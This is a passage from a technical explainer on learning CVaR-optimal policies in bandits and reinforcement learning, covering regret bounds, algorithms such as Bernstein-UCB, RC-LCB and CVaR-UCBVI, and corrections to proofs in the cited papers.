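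The inconsistency comes from resetting α or the limit mid-episode. If the agent instead carries the threshold forward, the rest of its plan remains optimal for the remaining threshold, as the Bellman equations require. Bäuerle and Ott propose this as a time-consistent interpretation of the criterion, in which the decision-maker fixes a threshold at the start rather than a risk level.

The agent's effective risk level changes during an episode. If an agent always gambles and α = 0.05, the worst 5% of episodes are exactly those with a total cost of 18, and all of them begin with a cost of 8. Once the agent has incurred the 8, the probability of a total of 18 is 10%, so the level has risen from 0.05 to 0.10. If the first cost is 0, the episode can no longer be among the worst 5%. In *Beyond CVaR*, Moghimi and Ku (2025) compute these changing levels to explain what a trained policy is guarding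 against at each point. They also note that an algorithm that applies one fixed risk measure at every step can optimise neither the risk of the total cost nor a consistent step-by-step criterion.

Shapiro and Li recall that, among coherent risk measures that depend only on the distribution of the cost, only the expectation and the worst case can be written as a chain of risk measures, one for each step. These are the two ends of the CVaR scale. At any level in between, iterated CVaR avoids the dependence on costs already paid because it is time consistent, but it is a different criterion from the CVaR of the total cost.

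### Tracking the risk level instead

Since the effective risk level changes along an episode, an agent could track that level rather than the threshold. This is practical because a risk level always lies between 0 and 1, while accumulated rewards may have no convenient bound. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) traces the idea to a 2015 procedure that many later methods relied on until counterexamples published in 2023 showed that it can return a suboptimal policy.

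CVaR is also the lowest expected return that an adversary can produce by making some outcomes up to 1/α times as likely. Each time the adversary makes a next state more likely, the risk level there rises by the same factor. Godbout and Durand show that the procedure lets the adversary choose these factors separately at each state and risk level, and that the choices may not match the reweighting of whole episodes that defines the policy's CVaR. In that case, the computed value is higher than the policy's actual CVaR. They also construct an MDP in which no single policy based on the state and risk level is optimal for every starting level, and recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest.

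The agent updates the threshold using only the rewards it has received, whereas updates to the risk level depend on what the policy will do later.

### Rounding to a grid

If costs are whole numbers, as in the two-step example, b takes finitely many values from any given start and the agent can solve the Bellman equations exactly. In general, b can be any real number. Wang and colleagues, following Bastani and colleagues, round each reward up to the next multiple of a small number η. If the starting threshold is also a multiple of η, b remains one. The agent still acts in the real environment and receives the real rewards, but it subtracts the rounded rewards from b.

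Chen shows that, in the rounded problem, searching only the grid points still finds an optimal threshold. For any fixed policy, the expression in the CVaR formula is piecewise linear in the threshold, with breakpoints only at possible values of the return. These values lie on the grid, so the expression reaches its maximum at a grid point.

The loss from rounding comes from the rewards themselves. Wang and colleagues bound it with two comparisons:

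- The best CVaR in the rounded problem is at least the best CVaR in the real one, because rounding up never lowers a return.
- The policy's real CVaR is at most Hη/α below its CVaR in the rounded problem. Rounding changes the return by at most η per step, which changes the expected shortfall by at most Hη, and the CVaR formula divides the shortfall by α.

The first comparison is harder to prove than it sounds because it requires running a policy designed for exact rewards in an environment that shows only rounded ones. Wang and colleagues have the policy sample a plausible exact reward at random and store it, and they extend the optimality theorem to policies that use such stored samples. The earlier proof by Bastani and colleagues skipped this step.

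Together, the comparisons show that rounding adds at most Hη/α per episode to the CVaR regret, or KHη/α in total. With H = 10, α = 0.05 and η = 0.001, that is 0.2 per episode, which is large when returns lie between 0 and 1. The bound is looser than necessary by a factor of 1/α, because if two returns never differ by more than Hη, their CVaRs also differ by at most Hη. The loss in this example is therefore at most 0.01 per episode.

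A finer grid takes more computation. For each state, action, step and threshold, the agent averages over all next states and all rounded rewards, which takes on the order of S²AH/η² operations per episode. Halving η therefore halves the error bound but quadruples the computation. With 10 states and 4 actions, the example above needs about four billion operations per episode.

Wang and colleagues suggest η = 1/√K, which gives a total running time of order S²AHK². Their bound on the added regret then becomes H√K/α, which grows with K as fast as the leading term of their general regret bound, √(SAK)/α. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is larger than that term whenever H exceeds √(SA), although they describe the added regret as lower order. Choosing η = 1/K would keep the added regret below H/α for any number of episodes, but the running time would grow like K³.

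## How hard is tail risk with a single decision?

If an episode consists of a single decision, the agent has no earlier costs to track, so it doesn't need a tracking variable. It still has to learn about a tail that it rarely sees. The multi-armed bandit isolates this difficulty. The agent has A options, called arms. In each of K episodes, it pulls one arm and observes a reward or a cost from that arm's unknown distribution. Regret is the sum, over all arms, of the gap between that arm and the best arm multiplied by the number of times the agent pulls it.

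### Two arms that are hard to tell apart

Suppose the objective is CVaR with α = 0.05 and rewards are 0 or 1. One arm gives 1 with probability 0.95 and another with probability 0.96. The worst 5% of the first arm's outcomes are all zeros, so its CVaR is 0. The second arm gives 0 only 4% of the time, so its worst 5% includes some ones, and its CVaR is 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2. Choosing the first arm therefore loses 0.2 per episode, even though the arms' probabilities of giving 1 differ by only 0.01.

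In general, rewards that equal 1 with probability 1 − α have a CVaR of 0, and raising that probability by ε raises the CVaR to ε/α. Wang and colleagues show that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, which measures how much evidence one observation gives on average for telling them apart, is at most 2ε²/α. The agent therefore needs on the order of α/ε² pulls, or 1/(αg²) in terms of the CVaR gap g = ε/α. In the example, that is about 500 pulls. Detecting a gap of 0.2 between two means would take on the order of 1/g² = 25 pulls.

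The lower bound on regret follows from two problems that any given algorithm can barely distinguish. In the first, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − α + ε, and every other arm does so with probability 1 − α. The algorithm pulls at least one of these other arms at most K/(A − 1) times on average. The second problem differs only in that arm, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − α + 2ε and is therefore the best. In both problems, every pull of a suboptimal arm adds at least ε/α to the regret.

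The agent can notice the change only by pulling the neglected arm, so the evidence it collects is at most 8ε²/α per pull, or 8ε²K/((A − 1)α) in total. Setting ε² = (A − 1)α/(8K) makes this total equal to 1, which is too little for the agent to behave very differently in the two problems. If it pulls arm 1 in at most half of the episodes, it does badly in the first problem, and if it pulls arm 1 more often than that, it does badly in the second. In at least one of them, its expected regret is at least

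√((A − 1)K/α) / (24e), for α below 1/2.

The theorem requires K ≥ √((A − 1)/(8α)), but this condition is too weak. The construction needs 2ε ≤ α, which requires K ≥ (A − 1)/(2α). With ten arms and α = 0.05, the minimum is 90 episodes rather than 5.

The corresponding rate for expected reward is √(AK), so the tail criterion multiplies the rate by 1/√α, which is about 4.5 at α = 0.05 and 10 at α = 0.01. The same argument applies to multi-step problems if each sequence of actions is treated as an arm.

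Bongole and colleagues study the CVaR of the learner's total regret. For this quantity, *Lower bounds for Bayesian CVaR in interactive problems with local differential privacy* (2026) gives a lower bound of order σ√(AK log(1/α)) when rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The CVaR averages regret over the worst share α of learning runs.

### Bernstein-UCB

An upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm gives each arm an optimistic score and pulls the arm with the highest one. Bernstein-UCB, the algorithm of Wang and colleagues, applies the optimism to the shortfall. For an arm with n past rewards, it averages the shortfalls (b − r)^+ over those rewards, subtracts a bonus and puts the result into the CVaR formula:

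score = max over b of { b − (average shortfall − bonus) / α },

bonus = √(2α log(AK/δ) / n) + log(AK/δ) / n.

The bonus does not depend on b, so the score is simply the CVaR of the arm's past rewards plus bonus/α.

The √α in the bonus comes from the variance of the shortfall. At the optimal threshold b, the VaR, a reward falls below b with probability at most α, so the shortfall is nonzero at most that often. With rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall never exceeds 1, so its variance is at most α. Bernstein's inequality uses this variance and bounds the error of the average shortfall over n pulls at order √(α/n), while Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range and gives √(1/n). Dividing by α makes these errors 1/√(αn) and 1/(α√n). With α = 0.05 and 1,000 pulls, these are 0.14 and 0.63, leaving out logarithms.

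With high probability, the best arm's score is at least its true CVaR, even though the agent does not know the optimal threshold and the variance can be larger at other thresholds. This is because the score is a maximum over thresholds b, so it is never lower than its value at the optimal one.

The arm that the agent pulls has the highest score, so the regret in that episode is at most the arm's bonus/α plus the amount by which its empirical CVaR exceeds its true CVaR. To bound this second part, Wang and colleagues prove that the empirical CVaR of n rewards is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

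√(3 log(2/δ) / (αn)) + 15 log(2/δ) / (αn)

of the true one, once n is at least 25 log(2/δ). The inequality holds for all rewards between 0 and 1, including those with blocks of identical outcomes. The proof imagines that nature draws a random rank between 0 and 1 and pays the reward found at that rank of the distribution. Ranks do not tie even when rewards do, so the worst α share of a sample is always well defined.

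Adding up these errors over all episodes gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ 4√(AK/α)·L + 16AL²/α, where L = log(AK/δ).

The first term matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithms, so no algorithm can have a better worst-case rate in A, K or α. But with ten arms and α = δ = 0.05, the upper bound becomes informative only after about 3.5 million episodes, when it drops below K, the largest possible regret.

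### CVaR-UCB and Brown-UCB

Tamkin and colleagues proposed two other algorithms in 2019. CVaR-UCB draws a confidence band of constant width around an arm's whole cumulative distribution and uses the most favourable distribution inside the band. This effectively moves a share of probability equal to the band's width from the lowest observed rewards to the highest possible reward.

After 1,000 pulls, the 95% confidence band is 0.043 wide, so at α = 0.05 CVaR-UCB discards most of the tail it has observed. With fewer than about 740 pulls, it discards all of it. The band is wider than necessary in the tail, because the share of rewards below the 5% point varies between samples with a standard deviation of only 0.007, less than half the standard deviation at the median. This excess width makes the regret bound for CVaR-UCB grow like 1/α instead of 1/√α, although Wang and colleagues say the algorithm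 may work better in practice when α is not close to zero.

Brown-UCB has nearly the same form as Bernstein-UCB, but it adds √(5 log(3/δ) / (αn)) to the empirical CVaR and omits the 1/n term. Its regret bound appears to match the lower bound, but Wang and colleagues point out that the proof assumes continuous rewards. For such rewards, CVaR is the average of all rewards at or below the VaR, and applying Hoeffding's inequality to the lowest αn observations is roughly enough. CVaR no longer has this form when many rewards are identical, as with the 0-or-1 rewards in the lower bound.

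*Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* (Baudry, Gautron and colleagues, 2020) finds a different fault in Brown-UCB. The algorithm relies on two inequalities derived for losses, which swap roles when applied to rewards. For rewards, the probability of overestimating the CVaR by x falls like exp(−αx²n/5), but the available bound on underestimating it falls only like exp(−2α²x²n). An optimistic algorithm has to guard against underestimation, so the bonus that these inequalities support scales as 1/α. With this correction, Brown-UCB is the same as an older algorithm, U-UCB. Bernstein-UCB still achieves the original rate for all bounded rewards, using a different proof.

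### Regret on a fixed problem

The rate √(AK/α) describes the hardest problem for each K, in which the gap between arms shrinks as K grows. On a fixed problem, regret can grow much more slowly, like log K. Baudry and colleagues prove that any algorithm with low regret on every problem must pull a suboptimal arm at least about log K / D times, where D is the smallest KL divergence between the arm's distribution and one whose CVaR would match the best arm's. The agent must therefore pull an arm more often if a small change to its distribution would make it optimal.

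Their algorithms reach this bound, including the constant, by Thompson sampling. Instead of adding a bonus, Thompson sampling draws a random plausible version of each arm and pulls the arm whose version is best. For bounded continuous rewards, the algorithm B-CVTS does this in four steps:

1. For each arm, it lists all past rewards and adds the highest possible reward to the list.
2. It gives the items on the list random weights that sum to 1.
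3. It computes the CVaR of the weighted list.
4. It pulls the arm with the highest result.

When the list is short, the weights vary a lot between draws, so an arm the agent knows little about sometimes gets a high value and is tried again.

In simulations with six arms and α = 0.01, B-CVTS had an average regret of 41 after 10,000 episodes, compared with 489 for U-UCB and 518 for CVaR-UCB. Regret for U-UCB and CVaR-UCB was still growing in proportion to the number of episodes, so they had learned almost nothing. Baudry and colleagues also tested the algorithms on a crop simulator, where the arms were seven planting dates for maize and the reward was the yield. At α = 0.05, total regret was 700 tonnes per hectare for B-CVTS, 1,891 for CVaR-UCB and 5,687 for U-UCB. These experiments predate Bernstein-UCB, whose smaller bonus might have narrowed the difference.

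Later work drops the assumption that rewards are bounded. *Preference-centric Bandits* (2025) extends logarithmic CVaR regret to sub-Gaussian rewards, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. *Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards* (Chang, 2026) proves that a close relative of B-CVTS attains the best possible constant for such rewards, under CVaR and every other continuous risk measure. The earlier probability bounds fail in this setting because the number of random weights grows with the data. Chang's analysis therefore groups the observations into a fixed number of bins, which leaves a fixed number of weights to control. The theorem requires a bounded probability density, so it excludes the 0-or-1 rewards used in the lower bound.

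### A limit on the CVaR of the cost

When CVaR is a constraint, the best arm is the one with the lowest mean cost among those whose CVaR is within the budget d, so the agent must learn both the mean and the CVaR of each arm's cost. Kagrecha and colleagues solve this problem with an algorithm called RC-LCB (risk-constrained lower confidence bound). They assume sub-Gaussian costs with a known parameter σ, which is similar to a standard deviation, and treat heavier tails separately.

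RC-LCB first pulls every arm once. Before each later episode it computes a margin of error for the CVaR of each arm,

w(n) = (1/α) √(log(2c₁K²) / (c₂n)),

where n is the number of times it has pulled the arm, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend only on σ. It then chooses an arm as follows:

1. It forms the plausibly feasible set, which contains every arm whose empirical CVaR is at most d + w(n).
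2. Within this set, it pulls the arm with the lowest optimistic mean cost, which is the average observed cost minus 2σ√(log K / n).
3. If the set is empty, it pulls the arm with the lowest optimistic CVaR, which is the empirical CVaR minus w(n).

After the last episode, RC-LCB reports whether the problem is feasible, meaning that at least one arm meets the limit. It reports yes if the set is not empty.

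The algorithm is optimistic about both whether an arm is permitted and how much it costs. It could not require proof of safety instead, because it is not given a safe arm to start from. The fallback in step 3 amounts to relaxing the limit until one arm meets it. When there are several limits, Kagrecha and colleagues rank them by importance and drop the least important first.

### Three kinds of wrong arm

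Suppose a delivery robot has four routes and may use only those whose damage has a CVaR of at most d = 20. Three of the routes are wrong choices, each for a different reason. The table gives the leading term of the bound on the average number of times RC-LCB pulls each of them. The remaining terms add at most 5 pulls. A route's "gap" is how much its mean cost exceeds 8, the mean cost of the best permitted route, and its "excess" is how much its CVaR exceeds 20.

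| Route | Mean cost | CVaR | Bound on expected pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best permitted | 8 | 15 | none |
| Permitted but costlier | 10 | 12 | 16σ² log K / gap² |
| Deceiver | 6 | 40 | 4 log(2c₁K²) / (c₂α² excess²) |
| Too risky and costlier | 11 | 30 | the smaller of the two bounds above |

All of these bounds grow only like log K. The agent can reject the costlier permitted route on its mean alone, as in an ordinary bandit, so the bound for that route does not depend on α. The deceiver has the lowest mean cost, so the agent can reject it only on its tail, which adds a factor of 1/α² to the bound, or 400 at α = 0.05. The agent can reject the last route on either its mean or its tail, and the bound depends on whichever takes fewer pulls.

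The bound for the deceiver follows from the margin of error w(n). With probability at least 1 − 1/K, the arm's empirical CVaR stays within w(n) of its true CVaR throughout. In that case the arm leaves the set once 2w(n) is smaller than its excess, and solving for n gives the bound. Otherwise the agent might pull the arm K times, but this happens with probability at most 1/K, so it adds at most one pull on average.

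Kagrecha and colleagues measure performance by two sums. Suboptimality regret adds up the gaps in mean cost over pulls of permitted arms. For each pull of an arm that is too risky, infeasibility regret adds the amount by which the arm's risk exceeds the limit, so it equals the expected positive violation. For a fixed problem, both sums grow like log K.

The bound on pulls becomes very large when an arm's excess is tiny, but an arm with excess x adds at most xK to the violation. Balancing these two limits shows that the expected positive violation is at most of order √(AK log K)/α, however small the excesses are. This is worse than the rate of Bernstein-UCB by a factor of 1/√α because the margin w(n) scales as 1/α. For costs between 0 and 1, the CVaR inequality of Wang and colleagues would give a narrower margin, and the same argument would then replace 1/α² with 1/α in the bound on pulls.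 Judging by these rates, a CVaR constraint in a bandit need not be harder to learn than a CVaR objective. Over many steps, a constraint raises further difficulties because the agent can no longer check a short list of policies one by one.

Kagrecha and colleagues also prove a lower bound for each fixed problem. If an algorithm's number of pulls of wrong arms grows more slowly than any power of K, it must pull each wrong arm at least about log K / D′ times. Here D′ is the smallest KL divergence between the arm's distribution and one that would make it the best permitted arm, with a lower mean than the current best arm and a CVaR within the limit. The CVaR condition can only increase D′, so a limit can make it easier to rule out an arm with a higher mean. RC-LCB does not benefit because it estimates the mean and the CVaR separately and ignores how they are related.

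### Recognising an infeasible problem

If every arm exceeds the limit, RC-LCB settles on the arm with the lowest CVaR. It again pulls each other arm a number of times that grows like log K / α² divided by the squared difference in CVaR. At the end, RC-LCB also reports whether the problem is feasible, and it reports a feasible problem as infeasible with probability at most 1/K. The opposite error has probability at most A/K, but only once K exceeds a problem-dependent threshold that can be large.

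These probabilities fall more slowly than they would if the agent divided its pulls equally among the arms. Its error probability would then fall exponentially in K. Kagrecha and colleagues prove that no algorithm with low regret on every problem can achieve an exponential rate for both kinds of error.

For example, suppose the limit is 10 and two arms have CVaRs of 12 and 15, so the problem is infeasible. To keep regret low, the agent may pull the second arm only about log K times. If the second arm's CVaR were 9 instead, the problem would be feasible, but the agent could detect the difference only by pulling that arm. After n such pulls, the probability of a mistake is typically around e^(−cn) for some constant c, and with n proportional to log K this is a power of 1/K. An agent that needs a reliable answer about feasibility must therefore use more episodes to test arms that seem too risky.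 If those episodes do real damage, it may be better to test feasibility in a separate phase, where regret does not count.

### Thompson sampling for normal costs

*Risk-Constrained Thompson Sampling for Gaussian CVaR Bandits* (Chang, Zhu and Tan, 2020) replaces the margins of RC-LCB with random draws. Its algorithm, CVaR-TS, assumes normally distributed costs. In each episode it draws a plausible mean and variance for every arm and computes the CVaR they imply. It then pulls the arm with the lowest drawn mean among those whose drawn CVaR is within the limit. If no arm qualifies, it pulls the one with the lowest drawn CVaR.

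For permitted but costlier arms, they bound the number of pulls by about 2 log K / gap², compared with 16σ² log K / gap² for RC-LCB. This is an improvement when σ² is above 1/8. But the new bound cannot hold when σ² is above 1, because it would be smaller than the lower bound of 2σ² log K / gap² from Kagrecha and colleagues.

The results that involve the tail contain an error. A normal cost with mean μ and standard deviation σ has a CVaR of μ + zσ, where z is the CVaR of a standard normal variable, about 2.06 at α = 0.05. Chang and colleagues multiply μ by (1 − α)/α, which is 19 at α = 0.05. This contradicts their definition of CVaR and undermines their claim that the algorithm is asymptotically optimal for very small tails.

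The correct formula also reverses the conclusion of one of their experiments. They set a CVaR limit of 2 for 15 arms, treated the problem as infeasible, and reported that RC-LCB wrongly called it feasible in all 100 runs, while CVaR-TS did so in only 2 or 3. But the riskiest arm actually has a CVaR of about 1.9, so every arm meets the limit and RC-LCB was right.

The approach still has an advantage with the corrected formula, because the agent can calculate the tail of a normal distribution from its mean and standard deviation without waiting to observe extreme costs. The variance of the resulting CVaR estimate is about σ²(1 + z²/2)/n. Going from α = 0.05 to α = 0.001 roughly doubles the number of pulls needed for a given accuracy, whereas a requirement proportional to 1/α would grow fifty-fold.

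The advantage holds only if the costs are normally distributed. For the robot whose damage was 0, 50 or 200, the mean was 8 and the standard deviation was about 31. The normal formula gives a CVaR of 71 at α = 0.05, but the true value is 110, so an agent that relied on the formula would accept this robot under a limit of 100.

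## How is a CVaR-optimal policy learned with sublinear regret?

A bandit agent can keep a separate score for every arm, but a reinforcement learning agent has too many policies to score one by one. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, there are about 10^60 policies that depend only on the state and the step, and many more that also use the tracking variable. The agent can instead estimate the transition probabilities, which are the same for every policy, and build optimism into the calculations that use them.

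### Optimism without a regret bound

Keramati and colleagues applied optimism to return distributions. For each state and action, their algorithm stores an estimated distribution of future returns. Each update lowers the cumulative distribution function (CDF), which gives the probability of a return of at most x, by c/√n at every x below the highest possible return. Here n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state, and c is a constant. This moves probability from low returns to the highest possible return. The shift is larger when n is small, so rarely tried actions look attractive.

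For a fixed policy, they proved that repeating these updates leads to an estimate at least as high as the policy's true CVaR, with high probability and at every level α at once. They did not prove this for an agent that improves its policy as it learns, because updates that pick the action with the best CVaR may never converge. The algorithm also ignores rewards already received, so it can settle on a suboptimal policy even with unlimited data.

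The algorithm still learned quickly in simulations, including one in which it chose insulin doses for patients with type 1 diabetes. For three simulated patients, dangerously high or low blood sugar occurred in 4.2%, 1.4% and 1.7% of training episodes, compared with 11.2%, 2.3% and 3.3% when the agent explored by taking random actions. The algorithm had fewer of these episodes because it found a good policy sooner, not because it deliberately avoided dangerous doses during training.

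### The first regret bound

Bastani and colleagues proved the first regret bound for CVaR. Their proof starts from another formula for it. For a return X between 0 and 1 with CDF F,

CVaR_α(X) = 1 − ∫₀¹ min{F(x)/α, 1} dx.

The mean of any quantity between 0 and 1 equals 1 minus the area under its CDF. The function min{F(x)/α, 1} is the CDF of the worst α share of returns, so the formula gives the mean of that share. It holds for all distributions, including those where a single value has positive probability.

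The formula shows how errors in an estimated distribution affect CVaR. If two CDFs differ by at most ε everywhere, their CVaRs differ by at most ε/α. The two arms from the bandit example, which pay 1 with probability 0.95 and 0.96, reach this bound at α = 0.05. Their CDFs differ by 0.01 and their CVaRs by 0.2.

Before each episode, the algorithm estimates every transition probability by the observed frequency. It then subtracts a margin of error from each estimate, stopping at zero, and assigns the removed probability to an imaginary state. Once the agent enters this state, it never leaves and receives the highest possible reward at every remaining step. The algorithm also shifts the estimated reward distributions upwards. It then computes the policy with the best CVaR in this optimistic MDP and plays it in the real environment. The policy tries poorly explored actions because they seem likely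 to lead to the imaginary state.

The margin shrinks slowly: with 10 states, 4 actions, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, it is still about 0.094 after 1,000 visits. If an action leads to each of the ten states with an estimated probability of 0.1, subtracting the margin leaves each with only 0.006. The remaining 0.94 goes to the imaginary state, so the algorithm still treats the action as almost unknown.

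This excess optimism contributes to the high power of S in the regret bound, which is Õ(√(S³AHK)/α) for returns between 0 and 1. UCB-VI's bound for expected return grows only like √S. Bastani and colleagues attribute one extra factor of √S to subtracting the same margin from every probability and another to how they bound estimation errors. They expected a more careful treatment to remove both.

The algorithm was tested on a frozen lake, where an agent can take one of four equally long paths to a reward but gets nothing if it slips into a hole. The table gives the resulting means and CVaRs.

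| Reward at the end | Chance of success | Mean return | CVaR at α = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.729 | 4.37 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 3.24 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An agent that maximises the mean takes the path with the reward of 6, which adds about 0.62 to its CVaR regret in every episode. In the experiment, the optimistic CVaR algorithm stopped accumulating regret within 40 episodes, but UCB-VI did not. An agent that always played the policy with the best estimated CVaR, without optimism, also did not, so targeting CVaR was not enough without exploration.

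### The CVaR-UCBVI algorithm

Wang and colleagues leave the estimated probabilities as they are and put the optimism into the estimated shortfalls. Their algorithm, CVaR-UCBVI, runs a version of UCB-VI on the augmented MDP. It repeats five steps in each episode:

1. For every state s and action a, it counts the past visits N(s, a). It estimates P̂(s′ | s, a) as the share of those visits that led to s′.
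2. It sets V̂_{H+1}(s, b) = b^+ and works backwards from the last step, computing

   Û_h(s, b, a) = Σ_{s′} P̂(s′ | s, a) E_r[ V̂_{h+1}(s′, b − r) ] − bonus(s, a),

   V̂_h(s, b) = max{ min over a of Û_h(s, b, a), 0 }.

The algorithm records the minimising action for each step, state and value of b. It then chooses the starting threshold b̂ that maximises b − V̂_1(s_1, b)/α. It plays the episode from b̂, taking the recorded action for the current state and b, and subtracts each reward from b. After the episode, it adds the observed transitions to its counts.

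Without the bonus, the backward computation would simply solve the augmented Bellman equations for the estimated probabilities. The simpler of the two bonuses that Wang and colleagues propose is named after Hoeffding's inequality:

bonus(s, a) = √(L / N(s, a)), where L = log(HSAK/δ).

For pairs the agent has never visited, N(s, a) is set to 1.

An optimistic agent that maximises expected reward adds a bonus to its estimates, but CVaR-UCBVI subtracts a bonus from its shortfall estimates because a shortfall is a loss. The CVaR formula subtracts the shortfall divided by α from the threshold, so underestimating the shortfall overestimates the CVaR. With a threshold of 0.5 and α = 0.05, an estimated shortfall of 0.010 gives a CVaR of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.30, while an estimate of 0.006 gives 0.38. The error in the CVaR is twenty times the error in the shortfall at this α. Wang and colleagues call the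 shortfall estimates "pessimistic" because they lie below the true values, but the resulting CVaR estimates are optimistic.

For example, suppose an agent has tried an action 400 times. In 5% of cases the action led to a state with an estimated shortfall of 0.6, and otherwise to states with none, so the average is 0.03. With H = 10 and the other numbers as before, L is about 18.2 and the bonus is 0.21. Subtracting the bonus from the average gives a negative estimate, so the algorithm raises it to zero and treats the action as harmless. The bonus falls below 0.03 only after the agent has tried the action about 20,000 times.

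### Why the estimated CVaR is optimistic

Let V_h(s, b) be the true smallest expected shortfall from step h onwards. The proof needs the bonus to cover the error that P̂ causes in the average of this function:

| Σ_{s′} (P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)) E_r[ V_{h+1}(s′, b − r) ] | ≤ bonus(s, a).

The left side is the difference between an average over the next states seen so far and its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality gives such a bound for one fixed b and a fixed number of independent observations, because the shortfalls lie between 0 and 1. The function V_{h+1} does not depend on the data, so the number of states enters the bonus only through the logarithm L.

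The agent decides what to try next based on what it has seen, so the number of observations of each state-action pair (s, a) is random. Wang and colleagues therefore imagine that a list of next states is drawn for each pair before learning starts. Each time the agent visits the pair, it reads the next entry. The entries are independent however the agent behaves, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to the first n of them, and the proof can require the bound to hold for every possible n.

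The inequality must also hold for every b, since the agent chooses its starting threshold from the same data. Changing b changes the shortfall, and therefore V_h, by at most the same amount. After n visits, checking n evenly spaced thresholds between 0 and 1 is therefore enough. Every other threshold in this range is within 1/n of one of them, which adds an error of order 1/n. Checking n thresholds instead of one adds only log n to the logarithm in the bonus. Negative values of b need no check because rewards are nonnegative, so the shortfall is zero.

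Given this inequality, backward induction shows that V̂_h(s, b) ≤ V_h(s, b) everywhere. After the last step, both equal b^+. Suppose the claim holds at step h + 1. Then replacing V̂_{h+1} with V_{h+1} can only raise Û_h(s, b, a). The result is the true expected shortfall of action a plus the estimation error minus the bonus. The error minus the bonus is at most zero, so Û_h(s, b, a) is at most the true expected shortfall. This holds for every action, so it also holds for the minimum over actions. Raising a negative estimate to zero preserves the bound because a true shortfall is never negative.

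For every threshold b, then, b − V̂_1(s_1, b)/α is at least b − V_1(s_1, b)/α. Maximising both sides over b gives

best CVaR ≤ b̂_k − V̂_1(s_1, b̂_k)/α,

where b̂_k is the starting threshold that the algorithm chooses in episode k.

### From CVaR regret to a gap in shortfall

Let V^k_1(s_1, b̂_k) be the true expected shortfall, below b̂_k, of the policy that the agent plays in episode k. The CVaR of that policy is a maximum over thresholds, so it is at least the value at b̂_k:

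CVaR of the policy played ≥ b̂_k − V^k_1(s_1, b̂_k)/α.

Subtracting this from the bound on the best CVaR cancels b̂_k and leaves

regret in episode k ≤ [ V^k_1(s_1, b̂_k) − V̂_1(s_1, b̂_k) ] / α.

The agent therefore doesn't need to find the policy's true VaR. If b̂_k is a poor threshold for the policy, the policy's CVaR is higher than its value at b̂_k, and the inequality still holds. The factor 1/α enters the proof only here.

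### From the gap to the bonuses

The shortfall gap compares the same policy under the real transition probabilities and under the estimated ones with bonuses. Results of this kind are known as simulation lemmas. Let D_h be the gap from step h onwards. At each step, it has three sources:

- the bonus that the algorithm subtracted;
- the error from averaging V̂_{h+1} with P̂ instead of P;
- the expected gap at the next step, D_{h+1}.

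The averaging error takes some care because V̂_{h+1} depends on the same data as P̂. Wang and colleagues split V̂_{h+1} into the fixed function V_{h+1} and the difference between the two. The bonus already covers the error for the fixed function. For the difference, they bound the error in each transition probability separately and add up the bounds. The total is at most 1/H times the expected gap at the next step, plus a correction of 2HSL/N(s, a), which they cap at 1. Altogether,

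D_h ≤ 2 bonus + correction + (1 + 1/H) × (expected D_{h+1}).

The gap after the last step is zero. Applying this inequality H times multiplies each term by at most (1 + 1/H)^H, which is less than e, about 2.72. The gap at the start of the episode is therefore at most

e × (expected sum of 2 bonus + correction along the episode).

The expectation is over episodes that the policy generates in the real environment, and the agent plays one of these episodes. If the gap is large, the policy must be likely to visit pairs with large bonuses or corrections, and each visit increases that pair's count. Another concentration inequality, a version of Azuma's, lets us replace the expected sums with the sums along the episodes actually played. This introduces a factor of 2 and an additional term of order HL.

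### Adding up the bonuses

The bonus is proportional to 1/√N(s, a). If the counts increased after every visit, a pair visited n times would contribute at most

1 + 1/√2 + ... + 1/√n ≤ 2√n.

K episodes of H steps give KH visits across SA state-action pairs. The total is largest when the visits are spread evenly, so it is at most SA × 2√(KH/(SA)) = 2√(SAHK). With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and 10,000 episodes, the total over all 100,000 visits is at most 4,000, or an average of 0.04 per visit.

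However, CVaR-UCBVI updates its counts only between episodes. If the agent visits a new pair ten times in the first episode, each of the ten visits contributes 1. Wang and colleagues overlook this in their counting lemma, but the repair is simple because they cap the bonus at 1. While a pair's count is below H, the agent can visit it at most 2H times, which adds at most 2SAH over all pairs. Once the count reaches H, a single episode can at most double it, so the outdated count raises each later contribution by a factor of at most √2. Neither the added term nor the constant factor affects the rate.

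The corrections are proportional to 1/N(s, a), and the sum of 1/n grows only like log n. They therefore contribute a term that grows only logarithmically with K. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound is

regret ≤ 4eL√(SAHK)/α + 10eS²AHL²/α,

as Wang and colleagues state it. The repaired counting argument may change the constants.

The bound shows how regret grows, but it gives little information about regret over a realistic number of episodes. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and α = δ = 0.05, the bound falls below K, the largest possible regret, only after about 25 billion episodes.

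### Where the assumptions enter

The algorithm uses the known reward distributions to compute the expectation over r in the backward step. They also determine how b changes, so the agent only has to learn the transitions to the next state. The bonus can therefore depend on the total number of visits to (s, a), regardless of b, and each visit improves the estimates for all thresholds. If the algorithm treated each pair (s, b) as a separate state, a grid of √K thresholds would replace S by S√K in the bound. The first term would then grow like K^(3/4) instead of √K, and the second, which contains S², would grow like K, so the bound would no longer be sublinear. An agent that did not know the reward distributions would have to estimate them too, as the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues does.

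Returns between 0 and 1 keep every shortfall in the same range, giving the bound that Hoeffding's inequality requires. Chen also states that rewards must be nonnegative. With negative rewards, an agent with b below zero might still end with a shortfall.

The counting argument needs finitely many states and actions, because the agent learns nothing about one state-action pair from visiting another. With infinitely many states, it might never return to a pair, so it would need to generalise from one state to another. The correction term also depends on the number of states, which is why the second part of the bound contains S². The counts combine visits from all steps of the episode, which is valid only if the transition probabilities are the same at every step.

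The proof does not require continuous returns or a unique optimal threshold.

### Hoeffding and Bernstein bonuses

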